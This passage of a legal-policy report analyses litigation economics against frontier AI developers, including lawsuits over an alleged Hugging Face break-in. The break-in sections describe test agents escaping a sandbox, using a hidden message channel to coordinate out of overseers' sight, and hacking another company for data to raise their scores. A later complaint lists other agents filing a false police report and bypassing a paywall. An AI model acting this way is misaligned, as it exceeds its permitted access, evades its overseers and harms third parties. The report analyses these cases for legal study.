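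Claims about secret or copied data can fail before discovery begins, because even a rich plaintiff may be unable to describe what happened inside a competitor. In June 2026, a judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used xAI's confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

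Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that in September 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case brought by programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their code from the website GitHub. The court ruled against them partly because they had not made clear enough that they were challenging the use of their code as input.

The company that finds a safety problem is often not the one harmed by it. A testing startup might discover that a model helps people attack hospitals, but the hospitals and their patients would suffer the harm. To get an injunction, the startup would need a legal right of its own and evidence that it faced immediate injury.

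Small companies that own patents can also sue to enforce them. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) describes a suit by Many Worlds 2T Innovations over five patents. The result of the suit is unconfirmed. A patent owner usually has to compare its patent with the technical details of the developer's system, which takes expert work and often discovery.

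### Startups that depend on a developer

It is unconfirmed whether any AI testing, security or data startup sued a frontier developer in 2025 or 2026. If such suits are rare, it may be because many startups buy access to the developer's models or sell services to it. iyO and Cameo sued over names, and Cameo can sell celebrity videos without using OpenAI's models.

In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding startup Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf had to find capacity from other suppliers, and it is not publicly known to have sued.

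The risk of losing its relationship with the developer can make a startup's good claim not worth pursuing. Suppose a startup has a 60% chance of winning $1 million and would spend $300,000 on lawyers. The suit has an expected value of $300,000. If suing also creates a 20% chance that the developer will end the relationship, which would cost the startup $2 million, the expected value falls to −$100,000. The suit is worth bringing only if that chance is below 15%. A ban on building competing models gives the developer another possible reason to end access, even if it has never enforced the ban.

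Arbitration could also keep disputes out of public view, but it is a more likely explanation for OpenAI than for Anthropic, whose consumer terms send disputes to court. Private settlements are plausible for both. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026) reports that OpenAI tried to settle with iyO, and outsiders know about the attempt only because it failed. A settlement reached before a complaint is filed would usually leave no public record.

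Many startups may have nothing to sue over, such as a testing company that receives its fee or a data company whose client pays on time. Even a serious disagreement may not involve a legal claim, as in Cathedral's dispute with Anthropic over whether it had followed the bug bounty's rules.

Dependence probably matters most to a startup with one supplier or one large customer. A company that can switch between Claude, Gemini and a downloadable model has less to lose by suing any one developer. Switching still takes time because the company has to adapt its prompts and retest its product. A model it runs itself may also be less capable.

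## Can nonprofits sue developers over safety itself?

An advocacy group that does no business with a developer is freer to sue it than a startup that depends on it. But the group usually has no right to sue over harm to someone else, which makes it hard to find a claim. In autumn 2026, several nonprofits tried to get around this with California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets a claimant sue over a business practice that breaks almost any other law.

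Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, sued OpenAI on September 29 because the company's AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them from developing new models. Both cases are in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. As of early December, no ruling in either case is publicly known.

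### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. It ran the tests without the filters that stop its public products from pursuing dangerous cyber activity, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the sequence that LASST alleges:

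| Date | What happened, according to LASST | Why it may matter in court |
|---|---|---|
| By May 26 | Agents used a flaw in Artifactory, an internal software tool, to reach the internet | The escape came more than six weeks before the attack |
| June 26 | Agents took administrator control of the tool | It was a warning sign, if anyone at OpenAI noticed |
| July 5 | OpenAI took the compromised tool offline | It suggests that OpenAI knew something was wrong |
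| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents soon set up a new hidden message board | It may show that OpenAI ignored a known risk |
| July 10–11 | Agents used leaked passwords and a malicious dataset to take over parts of Hugging Face's systems | This is the unauthorized access itself |

According to the complaint, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through the hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). They were looking for data that would raise their test scores. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI. OpenAI maintains it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face informed it, days later.

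LASST took much of this from OpenAI's technical report and METR's independent one, both published on August 26. An author suing over training data has to pay for discovery to learn what a developer did, but LASST could write a detailed complaint from public documents. LASST will probably still need discovery to show what OpenAI's employees knew.

### What LASST claims

LASST mainly argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which a developer might also use against a researcher with a valid account. The law applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. LASST also accuses OpenAI of taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant", the law's term for code such as a virus.

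The word "knowingly" is the hardest part to prove. LASST alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and cites METR's finding that some of them described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". But courts have not decided whether an AI agent can know something in the legal sense, or whether its developer is responsible for that knowledge, as an employer can be for an employee's. LASST therefore also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects. The decision to resume testing on July 7 supports this argument if the people who made it understood why the tool had gone offline.

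LASST wants an order that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, or causing such access, directly or through its agents. It asks for its legal fees but no damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Axios that he hoped an injunction would lead OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models. The order might have less effect than that, because OpenAI could say after another accident that it had not knowingly caused the access. Judges are also reluctant to grant orders that only tell a defendant to obey the law, although a court can hold a company in contempt if it violates such an order.

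OpenAI called the break-in "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit". LASST represents itself together with Gerstein Harrow, a small law firm.

### How the Unfair Competition Law works

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI directly under the computer crime law, because it owned the computers and suffered a loss. LASST didn't own them, so it uses the UCL, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Under the word "unlawful", courts treat violations of other laws as violations of the UCL too, even if those laws don't give the claimant a right to sue.

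"Unfair" can cover practices that no specific law forbids, but courts disagree about how to define it. LASST argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by leaving others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. Lotz notes that the complaint refers to a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organizations to prioritize cyber defense.

The UCL covers a wide range of practices partly because it gives private claimants limited remedies. They can get an injunction or restitution, which means getting back money or property that the defendant took from them, but not damages. OpenAI took no money from LASST, so LASST can seek only an injunction, and it has to show that the violation is likely to continue or happen again. OpenAI can point to the changes it has made since July. In August, it promised to slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and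 training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST can respond with other incidents that came to light after July, including intrusions into Australian government websites and a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

Without damages, there is no contingency fee. The UCL does not shift legal fees, but another California statute lets a court order the loser to pay the fees of a party that won an important benefit for the public. In the formula for one-way fee shifting, pD − (1−p)C, the damages (D) are zero. If LASST had a 30% chance of winning and its lawyers' work cost $1 million, the suit would have an expected value of −$700,000. California courts can increase a fee award to reward the lawyers' risk, but in this example they would have to multiply it by 3.3 for the lawyers to break even.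 Suits like this therefore depend on donors or on lawyers willing to lose money. It is unconfirmed who is paying for either case.

### Has a nonprofit lost money or property?

A private claimant under the UCL must have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. California's voters added this rule in 2004, after some lawyers used the UCL to sue large numbers of small businesses that had not harmed any of their clients. Many of those businesses settled because they could not afford to defend themselves. The rule now protects OpenAI as well as small businesses.

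LASST says it lost staff time, because its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to explain the Hugging Face incident to regulators, other organizations and the public, and gave three briefings. For illustration, 36 hours at $60 an hour would come to $2,160. The California Supreme Court has held that even a trifling loss can be enough to sue, so the small amount is not a problem.

The best precedent for LASST is *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, which the same court decided in 2023. The association, which represents doctors, had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to Aetna's policy on referrals. The court held that salaried staff time can count as lost money or property if the organization spends it to protect a genuine mission it already had. But time spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it does not count.

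LASST existed before July 2026, so it did not invent its mission for this case. OpenAI can still attack its standing in several ways:

- LASST's work consists largely of legal advocacy, so some of the hours it spent studying the incident may look like preparation for the suit.
- Telling regulators about AI incidents may be what its staff would have done anyway, in which case the incident diverted them from little.
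- The medical association helped doctors deal with a policy that affected them. LASST mostly informed people about an event that was already over.

Even if the judge rejects these arguments when deciding whether the complaint is adequate, OpenAI may be able to raise them again after discovery. In the Aetna case, the dispute over standing by itself went to the state's highest court. OpenAI could also use discovery to demand LASST's timesheets and internal messages, since LASST has made its staff's work part of its claim.

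Diverted time might well not be enough to give a nonprofit standing in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to oppose something it dislikes. That decision does not bind California's courts when they apply California law. California is a good place to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta because companies based there usually cannot move a case from the state's courts to federal court if the claims rest only on state law.

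### Can OpenAI blame the agents?

California's AB 316 (section 1714.46 of the Civil Code) has been in force since January 1, 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

OpenAI therefore cannot avoid liability by saying that the agents chose to attack Hugging Face without any instruction. The section still lets it argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. LASST also still has to prove every part of its case, including knowledge if a law requires it. A judge may have trouble separating the argument that the agents acted on their own, which OpenAI cannot make, from the argument that nobody at OpenAI knew, which it probably can.

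The section's wording is another problem for LASST, though it would not be for Hugging Face. It refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. LASST would have to persuade the judge that its lost staff time counts as harm the AI caused, or that the section applies to the borrowed computer crime claim regardless.

No court is publicly known to have interpreted the section. According to Constantin, CNBC described LASST's suit as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

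A victory for LASST could also expose independent evaluators to lawsuits, because they "use" AI too and the section applies to them. If a court decided that running risky agents in a badly sealed environment counts as knowingly causing unauthorized access, someone could bring the same claim against a small testing firm whose agents reached a real company's systems, as happened in the tests Irregular ran for Anthropic.

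### The suit against five developers

The plaintiffs in the November suit are Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Their lawyers include Gerstein Harrow, Whitmer of LASST, and the firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Like the firms that represented the authors against Anthropic, these lawyers can reuse research from one case in the next.

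Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* starts with the Hugging Face attack and four other incidents. In the other four, OpenAI's models tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and got into an Australian government health database, and Anthropic's models submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The nonprofits argue that the companies cannot reliably control their models and that the danger will grow as the models improve.

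Much of the evidence is the companies' own statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a November filing for its planned stock offering, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Google DeepMind researchers have written that AI as capable as people could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could do severe harm. Nonprofits can collect these quotations for almost no money, and the companies will find it awkward to call the danger imaginary.

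These statements prove less than the nonprofits need, though. Amodei's estimate concerns AI in general, not a particular Anthropic model, and includes no date. Companies that sell shares list remote dangers because investors can sue them for leaving one out. A developer could also argue that it warns about these risks because it is trying to prevent them.

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. These claims are close to California's definition of a nuisance. A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it harms that person differently from everyone else. If the nonprofits are basing their UCL claim on nuisance law, the defendants will probably object that this avoids the limit.

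To establish standing, the nonprofits argue that they diverted resources from other work to respond to the companies' models. They have to show this separately for each defendant. That may be easiest against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused all the incidents described at the start of the complaint, and harder against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

Swenson reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models. The heading of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) refers more narrowly to advanced systems "that proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". The companies did not immediately answer Swenson's requests for comment, and no formal court response is publicly known.

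### Suing before a catastrophe

Lawyers were cautious about this kind of case before anyone filed one. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, their answer to whether anyone could sue to prevent an existential disaster was "Not So Fast". Whitmer is more optimistic about ordinary claims. He told WIRED that existing laws should be enforced against AI companies for harm they are already causing.

Courts can stop a harm before it happens. If a planned factory would almost certainly poison its neighbors, the neighbors can ask a judge to block it, using evidence about the chemicals and about similar factories. No one can offer similar evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened. The nonprofits have documented break-ins, but a judge might find that these justify better-sealed tests but not a halt to all new models.

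California judges can also decline to hear a UCL claim that would require them to do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court agreed that a judge should not use the UCL to supervise nurse staffing at a group of nursing homes, which was a task for a state agency. Deciding whether a new AI model is safe enough would be much harder than checking staffing levels. The nonprofits could reply that nursing homes had a regulator with the power to set those levels, while no American agency licenses frontier models.

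The cost of a bond could also rule out an early injunction, because California normally requires plaintiffs to post one. If a halt cost each of the five companies $10 million a day, a bond covering 30 days would be $1.5 billion. The judge could set a lower amount, but even 1% of that would be $15 million. Whether the nonprofits have asked for an early injunction is unconfirmed.

LASST's suit is less ambitious and has a better chance of avoiding these objections. It concerns an attack that already happened, and the order LASST seeks would place little burden on OpenAI if the company's tests are as secure as it now promises.

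### Why hasn't Hugging Face sued?

Hugging Face has the strongest claim. It owned the computers, it has its own logs of the attack, and its engineers' time probably cost far more than the CFAA's $5,000 minimum. It could ask for damages and legal fees under California's computer crime law. A negligence claim might avoid the dispute over what OpenAI knew.

Hugging Face is not publicly known to have sued. Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because "the obvious potential plaintiff" was not acting, and that he thought there were "structural reasons" for this. One likely reason is that Hugging Face's business depends on AI developers, including OpenAI, that publish models on its platform. Like the startup that risks losing its supplier, Hugging Face might lose more from a bad relationship than it could win in damages. It may also have reached a private agreement with OpenAI, or decided that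 a lawsuit would distract its staff. It has at least two years from the attack to sue.

### What attorneys general can do

A state attorney general can sue under consumer law without having lost money or property. On August 3, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They told the company to preserve 11 categories of evidence, including records of earlier break-ins and of employees' safety concerns, and warned that a court could penalize it for destroying any. They also demanded protection for whistleblowers and asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that the tests were under control.

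The letter did not bind OpenAI, and the attorneys general wrote only that the company "may have" broken consumer protection and privacy laws. A nonprofit could have sent nearly the same letter, but OpenAI would have had less reason to worry about the next step. Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed the company, whereas LASST cannot demand documents from OpenAI without suing first.

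Other states have gone to court. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before the break-in, and in September it asked a judge to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight. The result of that request is unconfirmed. On October 14, eight states filed separate suits over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Six of them had signed the August letter. The suits share outside lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), so even states pool their costs when they sue a frontier developer.

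California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, in the same court and under the same law as LASST. He added a public nuisance claim, which he can bring without showing special injury. He wants an injunction, civil penalties and the profits from what he describes as risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

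The penalties can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The maximum penalty for 80 violations would be $200,000. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, and counting each as a violation would raise the maximum to about $42.5 million. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and a judge could count those statements separately.

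| | Nonprofit | Hugging Face | California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss it must show under the UCL | Money or property, possibly staff time | Money or property, probably easy to show | None |
| Evidence it can get before suing | Public reports | Its own logs | Documents demanded by subpoena |
| Money it can win | Legal fees | Damages and legal fees | Civil penalties, possibly profits |
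| Bond for an early injunction | Normally required | Normally required | Not required |
| Likely reason not to sue | Cost, doubtful standing | Business with AI developers | Other priorities, politics |

Even a state can have trouble getting information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If OpenAI gives a state with its own investigators so little, LASST should expect a long fight in discovery.

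Bonta's suit may help LASST by uncovering evidence that LASST could not afford to pursue, but it could also make LASST's case seem unnecessary. A judge who orders OpenAI to change its tests at the state's request has little reason to issue a second order. The statute under which LASST could recover its legal fees also requires that private enforcement was necessary, so if the state wins first, LASST might have to show that it contributed something the state's lawyers did not.

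## Which changes would narrow the gap, and at what cost?

LASST's lawyers may have trouble recovering their fees even if they win, and if they lose, nobody will pay them. Legislatures can change such calculations by altering who pays the lawyers, what a claimant has to prove, or who may sue. Take again the invented claim for $150,000, with a 60% chance of winning, a $400,000 legal bill and an opponent who spends $4 million:

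| Change | What it acts on | Expected value of suing |
|---|---|---|
| None: each side pays its own lawyers | Nothing | −$310,000 |
| A losing defendant pays the plaintiff's lawyers | Plaintiff's costs | −$70,000 |
| Easier proof raises the chance of winning to 80% and cuts the bill to $250,000 | Chance of winning, plaintiff's costs | −$130,000 |
| AI tools halve the plaintiff's bill | Plaintiff's costs | −$110,000 |
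| A law clinic or defense fund pays the whole bill | Plaintiff's costs | $90,000 |
| An investor pays the whole bill for 30% of any award | Who bears the plaintiff's costs | $63,000 for the plaintiff, −$373,000 for the investor |
| Fee shifting and easier proof together | Chance of winning, plaintiff's costs | $70,000 |

Fee shifting or easier proof on its own leaves the claim unprofitable, but the two together make it worth bringing. None of these changes reduces what the defendant spends.

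### Who pays the lawyers

One-way fee shifting helps people with strong claims for small sums. If Congress let copyright owners who registered late recover their legal fees, many of the authors left out of the Anthropic settlement could find a lawyer more easily.

England uses two other methods. Since 2013, people who sue for personal injury and lose have usually not had to pay the defendant's costs. In copyright cases the loser still pays, but London's Intellectual Property Enterprise Court generally caps the amount at £60,000 for the stage that decides liability. A photographer suing an AI developer there would know in advance the most she would normally have to pay toward its costs if she lost, but the court could award her no more than £500,000 in damages.

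The best-known American evidence on loser-pays rules comes from Florida, which from 1980 to 1985 made the losing side in medical malpractice cases, whether plaintiff or defendant, pay the winner's legal fees. The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes found that plaintiffs dropped more claims under the rule, and that those who continued won more often and received more money. Defendants also spent more on each case they fought. The results suggest that the risk of paying the other side's fees discourages weak claims, but they don't show how many good claims poor plaintiffs gave up.

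One-way fee shifting removes that deterrent. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of winning $10 million, and the plaintiff would spend $400,000 on it and the defendant $4 million. Under a one-way rule, the plaintiff's expected gain is $640,000. If the loser had to pay both sides' fees, the plaintiff would have an expected loss of $2.96 million. A claim this unlikely to succeed may do little damage to OpenAI, but it could ruin a startup, which would owe the plaintiff's lawyers as well as its own if it lost. A legislature could limit the rule to defendants with at least $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold that state laws on frontier AI already use.

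### Anti-SLAPP laws in Europe

Anti-SLAPP laws lower a critic's legal costs by ending abusive suits early, and they make such suits more expensive to bring. The EU adopted a directive on these suits in April 2024. According to the International Press Institute (IPI, 2026), it covers unfounded or abusive civil cases with cross-border implications. A court can dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early and order an abusive claimant to pay the target's costs. Courts must also refuse to enforce non-EU judgments in suits they consider abusive.

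The directive protects research and its preparation as well as publication, so an evaluator could argue that it covers her tests. A case would normally count as cross-border if an American developer sued her in her own country, but it might not if OpenAI's Irish company sued an Irish researcher. A claim that she broke a clear ban on jailbreaking might also not count as "manifestly" unfounded, because it may be weak without being obviously hopeless.

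EU governments had until May 7, 2026 to write the anti-SLAPP directive into national law. None of the 27 had fully done so by the next day, according to a nonprofit coalition's monitor cited by Agence Europe. Eighteen had begun legislating, and only France and Malta had partly finished. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (EAPIL, 2026) lists the French decree as final, but *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français* (Granchet, 2026) reports that it disappointed free-speech advocates.

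EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026) reports that on July 15 the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 countries for failing to report complete measures to implement the directive. They include Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland, where X sued Media Matters. Scottish Legal News' *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections* reports that in November the law professor Justin Borg-Barthet told the Parliament that several countries had adopted only the minimum. According to the nonprofits' monitor, a law limited to cross-border suits would not cover more than 90% of cases.

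Austria's draft also covers domestic suits, but its penalties may be too small to deter a frontier developer. In a letter published in *Austria* (Komarova, 2026), seven press freedom groups object to capping penalties at three times the value of the claim. An earlier version allowed 100 times, so the maximum for a €10,000 claim would fall from €1 million to €30,000. The groups also want judges to consider the claimant's wealth, and they want protection from criminal complaints, which made up 20% of the abusive cases in a 2025 report.

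Britain does not have to follow the directive, but its government has backed a bill against abusive lawsuits (Katz, 2026, *UK Backs Bill to Protect Journalists From Abusive Lawsuits*). Press freedom advocates want stronger safeguards there too.

### Defense funds and law clinics

Free lawyers reduce a critic's own legal costs almost to zero and require no new legislation. They helped the *Sandvig* researchers sue the Justice Department and helped Encode respond to OpenAI. Law school clinics, such as Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, advise researchers before they publish, when a small change to a test may prevent a dispute. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, a nonprofit announced in 2023, helps pay for lawyers for good-faith security researchers who face legal threats.

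A legal fund can help more people by paying for work early in a dispute. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, $1 million could pay for 190 written objections to subpoenas or 16 anti-SLAPP motions, but only two full defenses at $400,000 each. Still, a fund that promises to pay for a whole case may prevent some suits, because the developer can no longer expect the researcher to run out of money.

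Such funds depend on donors and on someone's judgment about which researchers deserve help. Google provided seed money for the security fund, so a researcher in a dispute with Google would want assurance that the company has no say in the fund's decisions. A fund for security research may also turn down someone who tested a chatbot for racial bias. No known published study has measured whether funds or clinics lead AI researchers to test or publish more.

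### Investors in lawsuits

Litigation funders pay a claimant's costs in return for part of any award. They spread the risk over many cases, but they do not make a lawsuit cheaper, and they need large claims. If a funder took 30% of the award in the invented $15 million class action, it could expect $2.7 million for spending $2 million. It would refuse the single claim, requests for an injunction and the defense of a researcher, because none of these produces enough money to share.

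In 2025, US senators tried to add a 31.8% tax on litigation funders' profits to a budget bill, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong there. In the hypothetical class action, such a tax would cut the funder's expected profit from $700,000 to $223,000 if losing cases brought no tax relief. Some funders would then no longer accept the 40% risk of losing $2 million. It is unconfirmed whether Congress has since passed a similar tax.

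Other proposals would make claimants reveal their funders. The chief federal judge in Delaware has required this in his own cases since 2022. Supporters argue that judges need to check for conflicts of interest and that defendants should know who controls a settlement. But a defendant who learns how much money the claimant has can work out how long to keep fighting before that money runs out.

Rich people can also pay for suits against critics. Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor, secretly financed the wrestler Hulk Hogan's privacy suit against Gawker, which had published articles Thiel disliked. Gawker went bankrupt in 2016 after a $140 million verdict. If Thiel had been required to disclose his funding, Gawker would have known whom it was fighting, but it would still have had to pay for its own defense.

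### Europe's new rules on proof

A claimant normally has to prove every part of her case. Under a presumption, once she proves one fact, the court assumes another unless the defendant disproves it. This raises her chance of winning and can save money on experts.

The main example is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it treats AI systems as products, including those that people use over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, a date that *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day.

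Suppose an AI agent deletes a woman's family photos from her home computer, and recovering them costs €3,000. Her case could go as follows:

1. She shows the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a record that the agent was running when the photos disappeared.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can tell the developer to compile new documents and present them in a form she can understand, and it can protect trade secrets.
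3. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It does the same if she proves an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
4. If the developer cooperates but the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect probably existed or probably caused the loss. She does not have to explain how the AI works.
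5. The developer can disprove any presumption. In most countries it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The developer can't use its terms of service to limit what it owes her, so OpenAI's $100 cap would not apply. But the directive leaves the rules on legal costs to each country, and in much of Europe the loser pays, so she may still decide not to sue for €3,000. An organization can bring claims on behalf of many injured people if national law allows it.

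### Who could use the directive?

The Council of the European Union's text gives the right to compensation only to human beings, and only for certain kinds of damage. Most of the parties in disputes with frontier developers would get nothing from it:

| Claimant | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User with a medically recognized psychological injury | Yes, if a defect in the AI caused it | The directive covers psychological health |
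| Freelancer whose work files an AI agent deleted | No | It excludes data used for work, even partly |
| The same freelancer, if the agent also ruined a laptop she uses at home | Yes, for the laptop | It covers property with mixed use |
| Author whose book a developer copied | No | Financial loss alone is not enough |
| Job applicant whom an AI system rejected because of her race | No | It doesn't cover discrimination by itself |
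| Company whose systems an AI agent attacked | No | A company is not a human being |

Litigants will also dispute whether the directive covers a chatbot's answers, which courts have yet to decide. The directive covers software but not information, so a developer might argue that dangerous medical advice is information, like the text of an e-book. The injured user would reply that the software was defective because it produced the advice.

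The new rules also leave a gap for testing, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. That defense would help a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a test. Models on the market before December 9 stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification can bring them under the new ones.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law by August 2026, and that five countries had made no visible progress. An injured person generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company, so a delay in her country could leave her with the old rules. The law firm also notes that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold for the presumption about technical difficulty, which may conflict with the EU's aim of uniform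 rules.

A second law could have helped some of the people the directive excludes. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that provided for disclosure orders and presumptions in fault-based claims, which could have included discrimination claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new proposal in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, replied that the EU already has enough rules in the AI Act.

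### What easier claims cost

Stricter liability applies to small companies as well as frontier developers. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), written by an Austrian who builds software with Claude Code and is about to test a first public app, argues that the EU product liability directive matters more to such businesses than the AI Act does. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent its bill to parliament, so small developers had to prepare for a law before its wording was final.

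A startup that builds an app on someone else's model can be liable for all the harm if the model is defective. It may then seek repayment from the model's developer, but would have to pay for that dispute too. The directive lets a larger manufacturer that uses a small software maker's code agree not to reclaim damages from that maker, though the injured person can still sue the maker. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

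Inside Privacy expects the directive to lead to more claims, and some will be weak. A small developer may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of fighting it, as small Californian businesses once did under the Unfair Competition Law. The rule against penalizing a product merely because a better one exists gives developers some protection, but they may have to go to court to rely on it.

Critics also say that group lawsuits mainly benefit lawyers. The law professor Brian Fitzpatrick examined 688 federal class settlements from 2006 and 2007 and found that lawyers received about 15% of the money. That is a modest share, but class members receive much less than the remaining 85% if they don't file claims or if unclaimed money goes back to the defendant. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission found a median claims rate of 9% in a sample of consumer settlements. The Anthropic settlement had much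 better results, with fees of 6.8% and claims for 91% of the works. A settlement that paid each person $5 would probably have had a much lower claims rate.

### Leaving enforcement to public authorities

A public authority can act for people who can't afford to sue. They pay no legal costs, but they may also receive no damages, because a fine normally goes to the government. Public enforcement therefore works better for dangers that threaten everyone a little, such as careless testing, than for an author who wants to be paid.

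American states have chosen this approach for frontier AI. The Illinois and New York laws forbid private suits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general but lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers and recover their legal fees. Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins (2026)). For the smallest companies the law covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue.

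The EU can impose larger fines. Enforcement of more of its AI Act began on August 2, 2026, as described in EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), and developers of general-purpose models can face fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents by October, Stanciuc reports. It is an open question whether regulators have enough staff and money for such work, one of the subjects of Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

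*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) goes further and argues that developers should be prosecuted. Criminal penalties could worry a company that treats fines as a business expense, but prosecutors usually have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a civil suit.

Officials also choose which cases to bring, and politics can affect the choice. California's attorney general sued OpenAI, but officials in Texas and Missouri used their powers against Media Matters. If only the state can enforce a law, a small party has no remedy when the state refuses to act.

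### Bills that would limit developers' liability

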